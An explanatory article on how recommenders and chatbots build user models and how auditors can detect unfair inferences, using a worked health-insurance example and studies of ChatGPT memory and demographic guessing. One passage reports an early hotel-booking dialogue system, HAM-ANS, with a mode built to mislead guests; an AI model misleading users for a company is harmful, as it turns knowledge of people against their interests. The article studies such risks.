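# Fairness in how AI systems model their users and choose what to show them

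## How AI systems build and use models of their users

A recommender system is software that picks items, such as films, songs, news posts or products, for a person from a catalogue too large to browse. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language. Both can give different people different results, but to do so they need a user model, which is the usual name for whatever a system stores or infers about a user and uses to decide how to treat that user. Personalization means changing the system's output according to the user model.

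Much personalization is useful, such as explaining terms to beginners but not to experts. It becomes a problem when the user model contains inaccurate information about someone, or accurate information that should not have counted, and that person gets worse options without knowing that others got better ones. To judge such cases, it helps to know where the user model sits in the system and which decisions depend on it.

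### One request, four decisions

Suppose Dana, who has just left a salaried job to work for herself, asks an online assistant to find her a health insurance plan. The assistant has forty plans to choose from, which differ in premium (the monthly price), deductible (what the customer pays for care each year before the insurer starts paying) and the range of doctors they cover. Dana has told the assistant that she is self-employed. From her wording, past searches and postcode, the assistant infers that she is about thirty, healthy and short of money.

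The assistant now uses its model of Dana to make four decisions. First, it assigns her a role (role assignment), here "first-time buyer", which determines how many questions it asks and whether it offers the full comparison tool. Second, it gives each plan a relevance score, a number for how well the plan seems to suit her. Third, it chooses three plans to show and leaves out the other thirty-seven. Fourth, it gives a reason for its top choice, perhaps that the low monthly price fits a tight budget. A different model of Dana could change any of these decisions without changing the others, so someone who compared only the lists of plans would miss a difference in the explanations. Testing is needed to find out whether real assistants show a narrower range of plans to people who seem poor, because the mechanism does not imply that they do.

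"Self-employed" is a stated attribute, because Dana supplied it. Her age, health and income are inferred attributes, which the system worked out from other signals. These are much harder for her to correct, because she has never seen them. If she has a chronic illness, the guess that she is healthy could cost her a lot of money under a plan with a high deductible.

### Grundy, the program that recommended novels

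User models quickly mix facts that users state with inferences about them. The mixing is easy to follow in Elaine Rich's early program Grundy, which recorded the source of every entry in its user model. The *Preface* to a 1988 journal issue on user modelling dated the field's start to either 1978, with research on speakers' intentions in dialogue, or 1979, with Grundy. *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) described how Grundy acted as a librarian. A new user typed a name and a few words of self-description. These activated stereotypes, which Rich defined as clusters of characteristics. Each stereotype predicted values on scales such as liking for romance or tolerance of violence, mostly from −5 to +5, with a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Where stereotypes disagreed on such a scale, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by confidence.

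One user in Rich's paper had told Grundy that she was a feminist and an intellectual. The resulting model had more than thirty entries. It listed her as female, with the maximum confidence of 1,000, based on her first name. Grundy then used "woman" to infer a taste for romance (+3) and the lowest possible tolerance of violence (−5), though she had mentioned neither.

Grundy then picked one marked trait at random, gathered the books that trait suggested, compared each with the whole user model, and chose which features of the winning book to describe. So the options, the relevance score and the explanation already depended on the user model in 1979. In a sample dialogue, a man called John described himself partly as Jewish. Grundy inferred liberal politics and an interest in religion, and offered him a novel about a young woman who almost becomes a nun. John turned it down. Because Grundy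 kept a reason for every entry in the user model, it could ask him about the likely errors one by one until it reached religion, and then correct that entry.

Rich tried the program on 23 people. They liked the sound of 102 of its 141 suggestions (72%), compared with 54 of 114 (47%) when the program picked books at random. The random books also came with randomly chosen descriptions, so some of the difference may come from describing books in ways that appealed to each person rather than from choosing better books.

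### From a behaviour log to a ranked list

Most recommender systems since then have replaced Grundy's named traits with numbers that software learns from behaviour. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes the method that did best in a public competition to predict film ratings for Netflix. The system learns from a log of user feedback, which may be explicit, such as star ratings, or implicit, such as purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. It learns a short list of numbers for each user, called the user vector, and a list of the same length for each item. It then calculates the relevance score as the dot product of the two lists, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

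Koren and colleagues wrote of 20 to 100 numbers per vector. Two are enough for Dana. Let the first stand for how much she favours a low premium and the second for how much she favours a wide choice of doctors. Her earlier clicks, mostly on cheap plans, have given her the vector (0.9, 0.2). Plan A is cheap with few doctors and has the vector (0.8, −0.3), so its score is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66.

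Now Dana opens the page for plan B, which is expensive and covers many doctors. The system learns from the gap between what it predicted and what she did. If a click counts as 1 and the predicted score was −0.27, the error is 1.27. One common learning rule multiplies the error by the item's vector and a step size, then adds the result to the user's vector. With a step size of 0.5, far larger than a real system would use, Dana's vector moves to (0.58, 0.77).

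| Plan | Plan vector | Score before the click | Score after the click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheap, few doctors | (0.8, −0.3) | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| B: expensive, many doctors | (−0.5, 0.9) | −0.27 | 0.40 |
| C: middling on both | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Before the click, the order was A, C, B. Afterwards it is C, B, A, although the plans have not changed. A screen with room for two plans therefore no longer shows A, the cheapest.

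The full method applies such corrections to both user and item vectors across the whole log. It adjusts the vectors to minimize the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty on large numbers in the vectors. The penalty keeps the system from fitting chance patterns in the data.

The labels "low premium" and "many doctors" are a convenience. Learned numbers come without labels, and people interpret them afterwards. When Koren and colleagues examined the most important dimension a system had learned from Netflix ratings, they found lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious films with strong female leads at the other. A user's position on such a dimension may reveal a good deal about their sex and age, even if the database never recorded either or those fields were deleted.

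Current products use the same design. *Embedding Items at Scale* (Makeev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at the Russian internet company Yandex. A neural network turns a customer's recent history, up to 256 actions on the shopping site or 2,048 in the music service, into one vector. The relevance score is the dot product of this vector and an item's vector. Another program combines that score with other statistics to produce the final ranking. *From Sessions to Serving* (November 2026) describes a recommender for business content that updates its user vectors from recent activity in the background.

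Systems that rank posts usually filter them too. The social network X released the code behind its main feed in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) describes its stages. The system collects posts from accounts the user follows and adds others whose vectors are close to the user's. Ten filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts containing muted words and the like. A model then predicts how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions, including liking, replying, blocking and reporting, and each post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities. The system lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, keeps the top posts and filters once more. By May, according to the documentation from X (2026), the information the system gathered about the user for each request included their IP address and a record of what the feed had already served.

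In X's system, "relevance" means predicted engagement, weighted as the company chooses. X did not publish those weights in January, and they matter as much as the user model does. Similarly, an insurance site that trained its scores on purchases would be measuring which plan Dana is likely to buy rather than which plan would cover her best.

### New users and feedback loops

A new user has no logged behavior, which is known as the cold start problem. The standard remedy is to use data from other people. Koren and colleagues proposed adding a vector for each known attribute of the user, such as gender, age group, Zip code or income level. When there are no ratings to learn from, the penalty on large numbers keeps the user's own vector at zero, so the attributes alone determine how the model represents the user.

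Suppose Sam, aged 28, visits the insurance site for the first time. The system has learned (0.5, −0.1) for people under thirty and (0.3, −0.2) for his postcode, which add up to (0.8, −0.3). Plan A scores 0.73, plan C 0.17 and plan B −0.67. The site shows Sam plan A, the cheap plan, first because of what other people of his age and in his neighbourhood did.

Guessing about a person from group averages is often sensible, since it tends to work better than making no guess. But the errors fall on people who differ from the group, and they last longest where people use a service least often. A music service can learn a newcomer's taste in an afternoon, while a model of someone who buys insurance once a year may never move far from the group average.

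Group averages also depend on who used the system earlier. Grundy gave every new user the low-confidence defaults of a stereotype called ANY-PERSON, and added the MAN stereotype for anyone with a name like John. At first the MAN stereotype predicted a strong liking for fast, suspenseful books. Its values for pace and suspense both fell during the trial because, as Rich explained, the men who used the program were mostly intellectuals. A later user named John would have started with these lower values.

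Once a system has made its first suggestions, it begins to learn from the results. At Yandex, Makeev and colleagues trained the ranking model on the items the recommender had shown and what users did with them. *OneMall* (2026) describes the same practice in the shopping recommenders of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Each showing of an item to a user becomes one training example, so an item that is never shown produces none.

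This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's suggestions shape the data it learns from next. If Dana starts with her first vector, sees only cheap plans on the site and buys plan A, the earlier learning rule raises plan A's score from 0.66 to 0.78 and lowers plan B's from −0.27 to −0.38. The system now predicts more strongly that she wants a cheap plan, though she could choose only from the plans it showed her. A click on plan B would have broken the loop, but she could click on it only if the site showed it. Rich had noticed a similar effect in Grundy, where early inferences carried more weight than later ones because they influenced which questions and observations came next.

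### How a chatbot models its user

A chatbot built on a language model works from its context, the text the model processes when it writes a reply, so it doesn't need a user vector. The software around the model assembles this text from the company's instructions, the user's profile, the current conversation and notes from earlier ones. The model writes the reply piece by piece, and anything in the context can affect each piece.

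A chatbot's memory is what it keeps about a user from one conversation to the next. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT's memory covers details that users have asked it to keep as well as information from past chats, so an old remark about Thai food can affect a suggestion for lunch. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* explains that a background process called "dreaming" selects useful information from the chat history. Both the selection and the use of this information are imperfect. OpenAI's score for how well ChatGPT follows users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, but many replies still miss something.

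Chatbots make other inferences without recording them. If Dana writes that her old job "always took care of this stuff", the reply may change much as it would if she had said she was new to buying insurance. The model makes this inference while composing the answer, and the only trace may be a simpler explanation of deductibles. Reading a chatbot's memory therefore shows only part of its user model.

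The context also affects what the chatbot looks up. To find plans for Dana, a chatbot with a search tool has to write a query. "Cheapest plans for a healthy self-employed thirty-year-old" and "plans with a wide choice of specialists" bring back different pages, and a plan missing from the results is unlikely to appear in the answer. An attribute the chatbot has inferred about Dana can therefore filter out plans before the chatbot writes its answer.

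A conversational recommender, which learns what a user wants through dialogue and then suggests items, combines the two designs by using a model that turns text into a vector. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) describes the user in text, which may include past behaviour, a profile or stated preferences, and scores items by the same product of vectors as before. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses one language model to encode both the user's text and the item's.

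In this arrangement, the system turns Dana's conversation and the notes about her into a description, converts the description into a vector, and uses the vector to select plans. A language model then writes the recommendation. A wrong guess in the notes can affect every later step. For example, the note "Probably on a tight budget" can move cheap plans to the top of the list, and the explanation Dana receives then treats a low price as her own preference.

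### Kobsa's early warnings

Alfred Kobsa, a German researcher who built user models for dialogue systems in the 1980s, saw early that such models could be used against the people they described. In *User Modeling*, Kobsa (1993) pointed to HAM-ANS, a system from the early 1980s that held conversations about hotel rooms. It had a non-cooperative mode designed to mislead users and influence which room they booked, so knowledge of a guest's preferences could serve the hotel instead of the guest.

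Kobsa answered with guidelines, which he had discussed at greater length in a 1990 paper on the potentials and hazards of user modelling in dialogue systems. Users should know that a system models them, that the model may be wrong, and that the system may serve someone else's interests. They should be able to inspect their user model, change it and, where technically possible, switch it off. He also urged particular caution with long-term characteristics, since misusing them does more harm than misusing temporary ones.

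He doubted that all of this would work. In some systems, the user model might be too entangled with everything else to switch off. Inspection also looked difficult, because a large model would hold many trivial assumptions in a formal language that does not translate well into English. User models at that time still contained statements to translate. The definition proposed by Kobsa and his colleague Wolfgang Wahlster, which *Role of User Models* (1989) quotes, requires "explicit assumptions" about the user. Dana's vector of (0.58, 0.77) contains none, so even if the insurance site showed her the vector, she would not know what age, health or income it had assumed.

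## Finding out what a system infers about its users

Kobsa wanted users to be able to inspect the model a system kept of them. Auditors, meaning anyone who checks a system for unfair treatment, need to inspect it too. They can read the profile the system stores, request the data under privacy law, ask the AI model questions, or examine the numbers inside it. Each method has blind spots, so it helps to use more than one.

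### Stored profiles and data requests

The easiest step is to open the page where a chatbot lists its memories. Dana's might contain "self-employed" and "probably on a tight budget". But the page may be incomplete. *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that OpenAI redesigned ChatGPT's memory in June 2026. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out things ChatGPT uses to personalize replies.

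The software around the model can also give it facts about the user that no memory page lists. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *user awareness in frontier models* that some coding agents put the user's e-mail address in the model's context. An address often contains a name. In one test in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025), predictions from names alone were right 94% of the time for gender and 69% for race, but only 35% for age group.

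In the European Union, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company processes about them. A ChatGPT export includes the user's conversations and ratings of replies. The exports that researchers have studied also included a record of each saved memory, which let the researchers find the message that had triggered it.

An export cannot include inferences the model made while writing a reply but never saved. The law may not help much either. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) draw on legal scholarship to argue that the GDPR gives people rights over the data a company collects but almost no protection against what it infers.

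### What ChatGPT remembered about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used data requests to study ChatGPT's memory. Eighty regular users, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, obtained their data and donated it. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 users.

| Finding | Share of memories | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
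| ChatGPT created the memory without a request | 96% | Searched users' messages for words such as "remember" or "save" |
| The memory held personal data, as the GDPR defines it | 28% | GPT-4o labelled the memories; it agreed with human labels 74% of the time |
| The memory held psychological information | 52% | GPT-4o labelled the memories; it agreed with human labels 93% of the time |
| The memory was grounded in what the user had said | 84% | Matched its words against the user's messages and earlier memories |

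OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request, so doing so is not in itself a breach. But OpenAI also says it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. GPT-4o classified 7% of the memories, or about 140, as containing data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, which include health and religion. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 84 memories of any kind. About a third of the participants had health information in memory.

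Most of the psychological entries recorded desires, such as wanting to make changes in one's life. Others revealed more, including one that noted a fear of failure about major career decisions. That entry could affect how a chatbot words its advice to that person.

The 84% figure is weaker than it looks because the text used for comparison included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written. When Dash and colleagues compared each memory only with the message that had triggered it, the match fell to 47%. In a more informative check, GPT-4o judged that users had stated or paraphrased 77% of the memories, that another 14% followed logically from what they had said, and that 9% had weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. Some of the unsupported memories may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

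Most participants lived in the United States or Europe, and nearly three-quarters were men. The sample is too small to show whether ChatGPT remembered some groups less accurately than others. The figures also predate the June 2026 redesign of ChatGPT's memory.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool called Attribution Shield to prevent sensitive inferences. It predicts what memory a query might produce, warns the user if that memory would be sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to a question about strategies for quitting. The researchers built two versions, both of which learned from just five users' data, and tested them on about 36 queries. GPT-4o judged that 94% of one version's rewordings and all of the other's revealed less about the user. The researchers' own review found that 87% and 91% of the rewordings still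 produced a useful answer.

They did not measure whether ChatGPT then saved fewer memories. Rewording can also remove facts that the answer depends on. If Dana deleted "self-employed" from her query, she might get plans that only employers can buy. And rewording keeps the query's topic, which can be enough for a model to guess who is asking.

### Asking the model

Asking a model directly what it has inferred about a user usually reveals little. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations between users and three small open models, Gemma, Llama and OLMo. Some users mentioned only food, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with a particular group. When these users then asked "What is my race?" or a similar question, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of conversations.

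Indirect questions revealed more. After a conversation full of stereotypically Asian items, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user at a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a related technique. A user mentions one fact, such as lifting weights, and the model fills in an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about that user, with fields such as gender and religion.

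Such techniques can produce guesses the model would not otherwise have made. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no clue to the writer's identity, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and told the models to infer who had asked. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 named a trait nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. This shows what the models assume when told to guess, but not how often they make the same assumptions when they simply answer questions.

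Asking a model how sure it is about a user doesn't help much in judging whether its inference is right. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, had six models match three handwritten answers to their writers' ages and genders. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a model's stated confidence in an audit.

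### Probing the model's activations

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a user's trait from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe has a list of weights for each possible answer. It takes the dot product of each list with the activations, as a recommender does with user and item vectors, and picks the answer with the highest result.

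Suppose a model had only two activations, and Dana's message set them to 1.2 and −0.4. The probe's weights are (0.5, −1.0) for "low income" and (0.3, 0.8) for "high income". The totals are

low income: 0.5 × 1.2 + (−1.0) × (−0.4) = 1.00

high income: 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0.04

so the probe's answer is "low income". Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, and the weights come from training on examples with known answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues used introductions in which the user either stated a trait or gave no information. They added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, race or socio-economic status), recorded the activations, and trained the probe to predict the stated group or "no information". Accuracy on these introductions reached 100%.

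A probe's high accuracy can mislead, because the user's text alone may be enough to predict the same attributes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Chen and colleagues presented in 2024 as evidence that a Llama model forms a picture of its user. Those probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 when they read age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the model's activations. A classifier that used only words and letter sequences from the user's messages, with no language model, scored between 0.91 and 0.98. The original scores therefore cannot establish that the model formed a picture of its user, although it may well have done so.

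Probes may also fail on text unlike their training data. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on explicit cues, following the approach of Neplenbroek and colleagues. These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1 on similar text but only about 0.4 on real conversations. Probes trained on real conversations scored about 0.7 on them. The researchers had no true labels for these conversations, so they scored the probes against the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. A low score therefore means that the probe's predictions often differed from the model's answers, and either could be wrong.

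An auditor who uses probes should train them on real conversations and compare them with a classifier given only the words. Even a good probe shows only that information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to change the activations and see whether the reply changes. Outsiders can't do any of this if a company keeps its model's activations private.

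### When a stereotype outlasts the user's own statement

Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether users can prevent wrong guesses by saying who they are. In some of their 14,000 simulated conversations, the user stated an age, gender, race or socio-economic status, then spent six rounds on items associated with a different group. For example, a user who said he was a man might ask about clothing design.

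Stating an identity helped, but did not always prevent wrong inferences. When the topics were neutral, Llama's probe matched the user's statement more than 90% of the time at the end of the conversation. When the topics clashed with the statement, the probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. Gemma did worse. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe indicated the stereotyped group more often than the one the user had stated.

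These probes were trained on explicit introductions, so the result from Holmov and colleagues casts doubt on the exact percentages. Gemma's replies are stronger evidence because they do not depend on a probe. When the topics clashed with the user's stated gender, the share of its answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. The other two models showed no consistent rise. All three models are small and now old, and most of the stereotypes came from the United States, so newer systems need to be tested separately.

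Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to correct the models by adding the probe's weights to the activations. This worked well when the user had stated an identity. But when the user had not stated one, pushing the model towards "no information" made its answers to indirect questions mention the stereotyped group even more often.

### Which groups systems guess wrongly

Wrong guesses can be unfair even when a system applies the same rule to everyone. If it infers that anyone interested in fashion is a woman, it will guess correctly for many women but misclassify every man who shares that interest.

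Zaman and Garimella measured such differences using the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people stated their traits and asked the model Llama 3.3 70B to infer age group, gender and country from the remaining messages.

| Group | People | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
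| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model's written reasons suggested four stereotypes: technical topics meant a man, technical skill meant a Westerner, fluent English meant an American, and contemporary interests meant a young person. Written reasons are not always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer. Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation, because two-thirds of the participants were men and a model that leans towards the larger group will identify more of its members. But that cannot explain the errors about country. When the model named a country other than the four where participants lived, it chose the United States or Britain in 113 of 124 cases.

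These errors fit a pattern in which models default to certain kinds of user. The guesses that Panda and colleagues collected leaned towards male, white, urban, educated and well-off users. Holmov and colleagues found that three open models represented the average user as male, European and middle-income, though the models' confidence in these assumptions was low.

Some measures of accuracy can hide large differences between groups. Llama was right 76% of the time when it labelled someone a woman and 79% of the time when it labelled someone a man. An auditor who looked only at those figures would see almost no gap, even though the model failed to identify half of the women. Overall accuracy can hide even larger differences. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to infer people's race from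 single posts on X. It was right 79% of the time, the same score it would have got by answering "White" every time. It recognized 96% of the White authors, 22% of the Hispanic authors and 17% of the Black authors.

Some tests find no gap in accuracy between groups. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025), GPT-4o inferred age, gender and socio-economic status from X accounts about equally well for men and women, but o3 was clearly better at recognizing men's gender than women's. Auditors therefore need figures for their own system, broken down by group.

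More accurate guesses are not always better for users, because people lose some privacy when a system guesses correctly about them. Dana might prefer a system that made no guesses about her health to one that guessed well.

### An inventory for auditors

The findings can go into a table with one row for each attribute. The source column records whether the user stated the attribute or the system inferred it, and from what. The confidence column should give the auditor's confidence, based on whether different methods agree, whether users confirm the inference, and how often the system is wrong about people in the same group. The last column lists every decision that might depend on the attribute, including which ads to show. Yildirim notes that OpenAI can use memories to personalize ads for users who allow it.

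An inventory cannot rule out unfair treatment by itself, because results can differ between groups even when the system infers nothing about identity. Pagan and colleagues had models choose posts to recommend from the text alone. The models favoured posts about news and social issues, which older people wrote more often, so they over-represented authors aged 65 and above.

For Dana, a partly completed inventory might look like this:

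| Attribute | Source | Confidence | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | Dana stated it; saved in memory | High: she confirms it | Which plans she can buy |
| Short of money | Inferred from wording, searches and postcode; saved in memory | Medium: the memory and indirect questions agree | Which three plans appear; the reason given for the top choice |
| Healthy | Inferred from past searches; not in memory | Low: only an indirect question revealed it | How high plans with a large deductible rank |
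| About thirty | Inferred from wording and searches | Low: error rate for her age group unknown | Her role as a first-time buyer |
| Female | Inferred from the name in her e-mail address | Medium: names usually reveal gender | None found yet |

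## Deciding which differences in treatment are unfair

Dana's inventory links each inference to the decisions that may depend on it, but it doesn't establish whether those decisions treat her unfairly. If the insurance site shows her cheap plans and a wealthier user expensive ones, it may be serving both well, or it may be keeping good insurance from her. An auditor needs a standard to tell these cases apart, and should choose it before seeing the results, because the same system can be fair by one reasonable standard and unfair by another.

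Researchers often skip this step. In *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Deldjoo, Jannach and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 160 publications and found that most did not make clear which moral claim their measure of fairness rested on, or who was making it.

### Four kinds of harm

Unfair treatment can deprive a user of an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or a good insurance plan, because the system never offers it. *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) cites research from 2015 which found that women received fewer online ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men.

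A user may also get worse service. The system offers the same kind of help, but the help is less accurate or less useful, perhaps because the system learned mostly from other sorts of people.

A demeaning stereotype can hurt someone even if they lose nothing else. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which disabled people found chatbots' answers subtly offensive, and in which image generators showed little about disabled people except the wheelchair.

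Finally, a user can lose free choice. If the site hides alternatives from Dana or uses what it knows about her to push her towards one plan, it takes the decision away from her, even if the plan is decent.

These harms can occur separately, so a system that shares out opportunities equally may still insult some of its users.

### The same answers for everyone

The simplest standard is that the same request should get the same answers whoever makes it. A chatbot may word its reply differently each time, so the auditor repeats the request and compares how often each answer appears:

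P(answer | request, group A) = P(answer | request, group B)

The left side is the probability that someone in group A who makes the request gets that answer. In *Consumer-side fairness in recommender systems*, Vassøy and Langseth (2024) call the equivalent rule for recommender systems recommendation parity. It is a form of group fairness, which requires some measure of treatment or benefit to be equal on average across groups.

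An auditor can check this standard without knowing what anyone wants, by running a counterfactual test: sending the same request while changing only who the user appears to be. Under this standard, a company also cannot excuse worse offers by claiming that one group prefers them. And for many requests, there is no good reason to treat users differently. The meaning of "deductible" and the cheapest flight to Rome do not depend on who asks.

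Deleting protected attributes (traits such as sex or race on which the law restricts unequal treatment) from a system's inputs is not enough to meet the standard. Vassøy and Langseth note that researchers widely reject this approach because other inputs reveal the same traits. A postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for race.

The standard's main weakness is that it ignores what people want. A music service that applied it to age would have to recommend the same songs to teenagers and pensioners. Some researchers loosen the standard by comparing only the overall distribution of predicted ratings for each group. But a job site could pass that test while recommending nursing to women and engineering to men, as long as the predicted ratings had the same distribution for both.

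### Answers of equal quality

Under another standard, answers may differ as long as they are equally good on average. Let u(i, j) stand for how good user i would find the recommendations that the system makes for user j. Equal quality then requires

average of u(i, i) in group A = average of u(i, i) in group B

This standard allows personalization and measures something users care about. A system also fails this standard if it gives everyone the same answers but writes them for the majority.

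Some versions count errors instead. Equal opportunity requires that people who want an item be equally likely to see it:

P(shown | wanted, group A) = P(shown | wanted, group B)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who do not want the item.

Do and colleagues raise two objections to equal quality. First, it requires comparing satisfaction between people, which is difficult because one person may give four stars where an equally satisfied person gives three. Second, when some users are easier to please than others, the only way to equalize satisfaction may be to serve the most satisfied users worse, which helps nobody.

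### No user prefers another's recommendations

Do and colleagues propose a standard called envy-freeness. A system meets it if, for every pair of users i and j,

u(i, j) ≤ u(i, i) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. If Dana would rather have the list that the site made for a wealthier user, the site has treated her unfairly. If each of them prefers their own list, the difference between the lists is acceptable.

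The comparison uses only Dana's own view of both lists, so no one has to measure her satisfaction against anyone else's. A system that gives every user the best possible recommendations always passes this test, though it can fail the two standards above.

Testing for envy is intrusive, because the auditor has to find out how Dana would respond to lists she would never normally see. Do and colleagues designed an audit that occasionally swaps a user's recommendations for someone else's, while limiting how much worse the user's recommendations can get overall. An outsider could not run this audit without the company's help.

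A system can pass an envy-freeness test while serving everyone equally badly. The test also relies on responses that may be poor evidence of what people want or could do. *Personalization, Fairness and Post-Userism* cites research showing that women are less likely to click on job ads with masculine language, such as "rock star programmer". Whether they click is not evidence of their ability to do the job. An envy test based on clicks could count those women as content with other ads.

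### Personal behaviour but not group statistics

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to the average for their group, usually because the system knows the group but not the person. In the earlier example, the insurance site ranked the cheapest plan first for Sam, a new visitor, because of his age and postcode. A standard that forbids this lets the system use only what each person has said and done:

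P(answer | request, own behaviour, group A) = P(answer | request, own behaviour, group B)

If a system personalizes using only users' histories, two users with the same history get the same answers, whatever their groups. This is close to individual fairness, which requires a system to treat users alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. The approach is appealing because users can change what they click on but not their age. However, new users may get poor suggestions until the system has enough history to work from.

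Personal behaviour is hard to separate from group statistics, because a recommender interprets Dana's clicks using patterns in other people's clicks. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) draws the line where a conclusion starts to depend on knowledge about people in general, as when a system guesses at someone's health because they asked for help with a sick-leave e-mail. By the same logic, the site could score cheap plans higher because Dana clicks on them, but it could not infer from her taste for cheap groceries that she is poor and then show her whatever poor people usually buy.

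Recommendations that accurately reflect each person's own behavior can still preserve old disadvantages. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) gives the example of a job site where men are more likely than women to click optimistically on high-paying jobs. A system that learned accurately from each person's clicks would show men better-paid work. Burke concludes that the operator would have to choose salary as an outcome to control, regardless of users' clicks.

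### Uses the user would accept

Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that the flow of information should follow the norms of the context it comes from (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004). According to Taheri and colleagues, those norms depend on the type of information, who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, and the terms on which it is shared. Dana might expect a chatbot to use her illness when she asks about a medicine, but not when she asks for help with a job application.

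A use of information can violate this standard even if it affects everyone equally. For example, a company that used all its customers' health records to choose their ads might satisfy every equality above and still violate the standard.

There is no single formula for deciding which differences in treatment are unfair, but researchers can count how often a model violates a given standard. CIMemories, a 2025 test, gives a model a memory of facts about an invented user and then a task, such as applying for a bank loan. Labels mark which facts are appropriate for each task. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) cites medical history as an example of a fact that is inappropriate in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models had violation rates of up to 69% on the test.

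Asking users is another way to discover the norms. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Most felt comfortable with most of them, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Participants rated 166 of the inferences accurate but thought 23 of those were not useful for the system to know. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, saw no need for it to remember family or emotional matters. Taheri and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults, who were glad not to repeat their needs in every conversation but found that information about their disabilities turned up where it did not belong.

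What users say they accept is good evidence of what is fair, but it should not be the only test. People may accept a practice because they need the service. Norms can also be unsettled or unjust, so an auditor may have to argue for a norm as well as report existing ones.

### An example where the standards conflict

Suppose the insurance site has room to show one plan. Group A consists of 100 younger users, of whom 80 want plan X and 20 want plan Y. Group B consists of 100 older users, of whom 30 want X and 70 want Y. The site knows everyone's group but not what anyone wants. It could do any of the following:

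| Policy | Group A satisfied | Group B satisfied | Users who would prefer another user's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show X to everyone | 80% | 30% | 0 |
| Toss a coin for each user | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Show X to group A and Y to group B | 80% | 70% | 50 |
| Ask each user | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Showing X to everyone gives all users the same answer and causes no envy, but it serves group B badly. It even satisfies equal opportunity, because in both groups everyone who wants X sees it and no one who wants Y sees Y. The coin toss also shows that a service can pass several fairness tests without being good. It achieves the same answers, equal quality and no envy, but leaves half the users without the plan they want.

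Using group membership satisfies 150 people, 40 more than showing everyone X. But it denies X to 30 people in group B who would have got it if the site had ignored age. In group A, 20 people still miss out on Y, including Dana if she is ill and wants the wide choice of doctors it offers.

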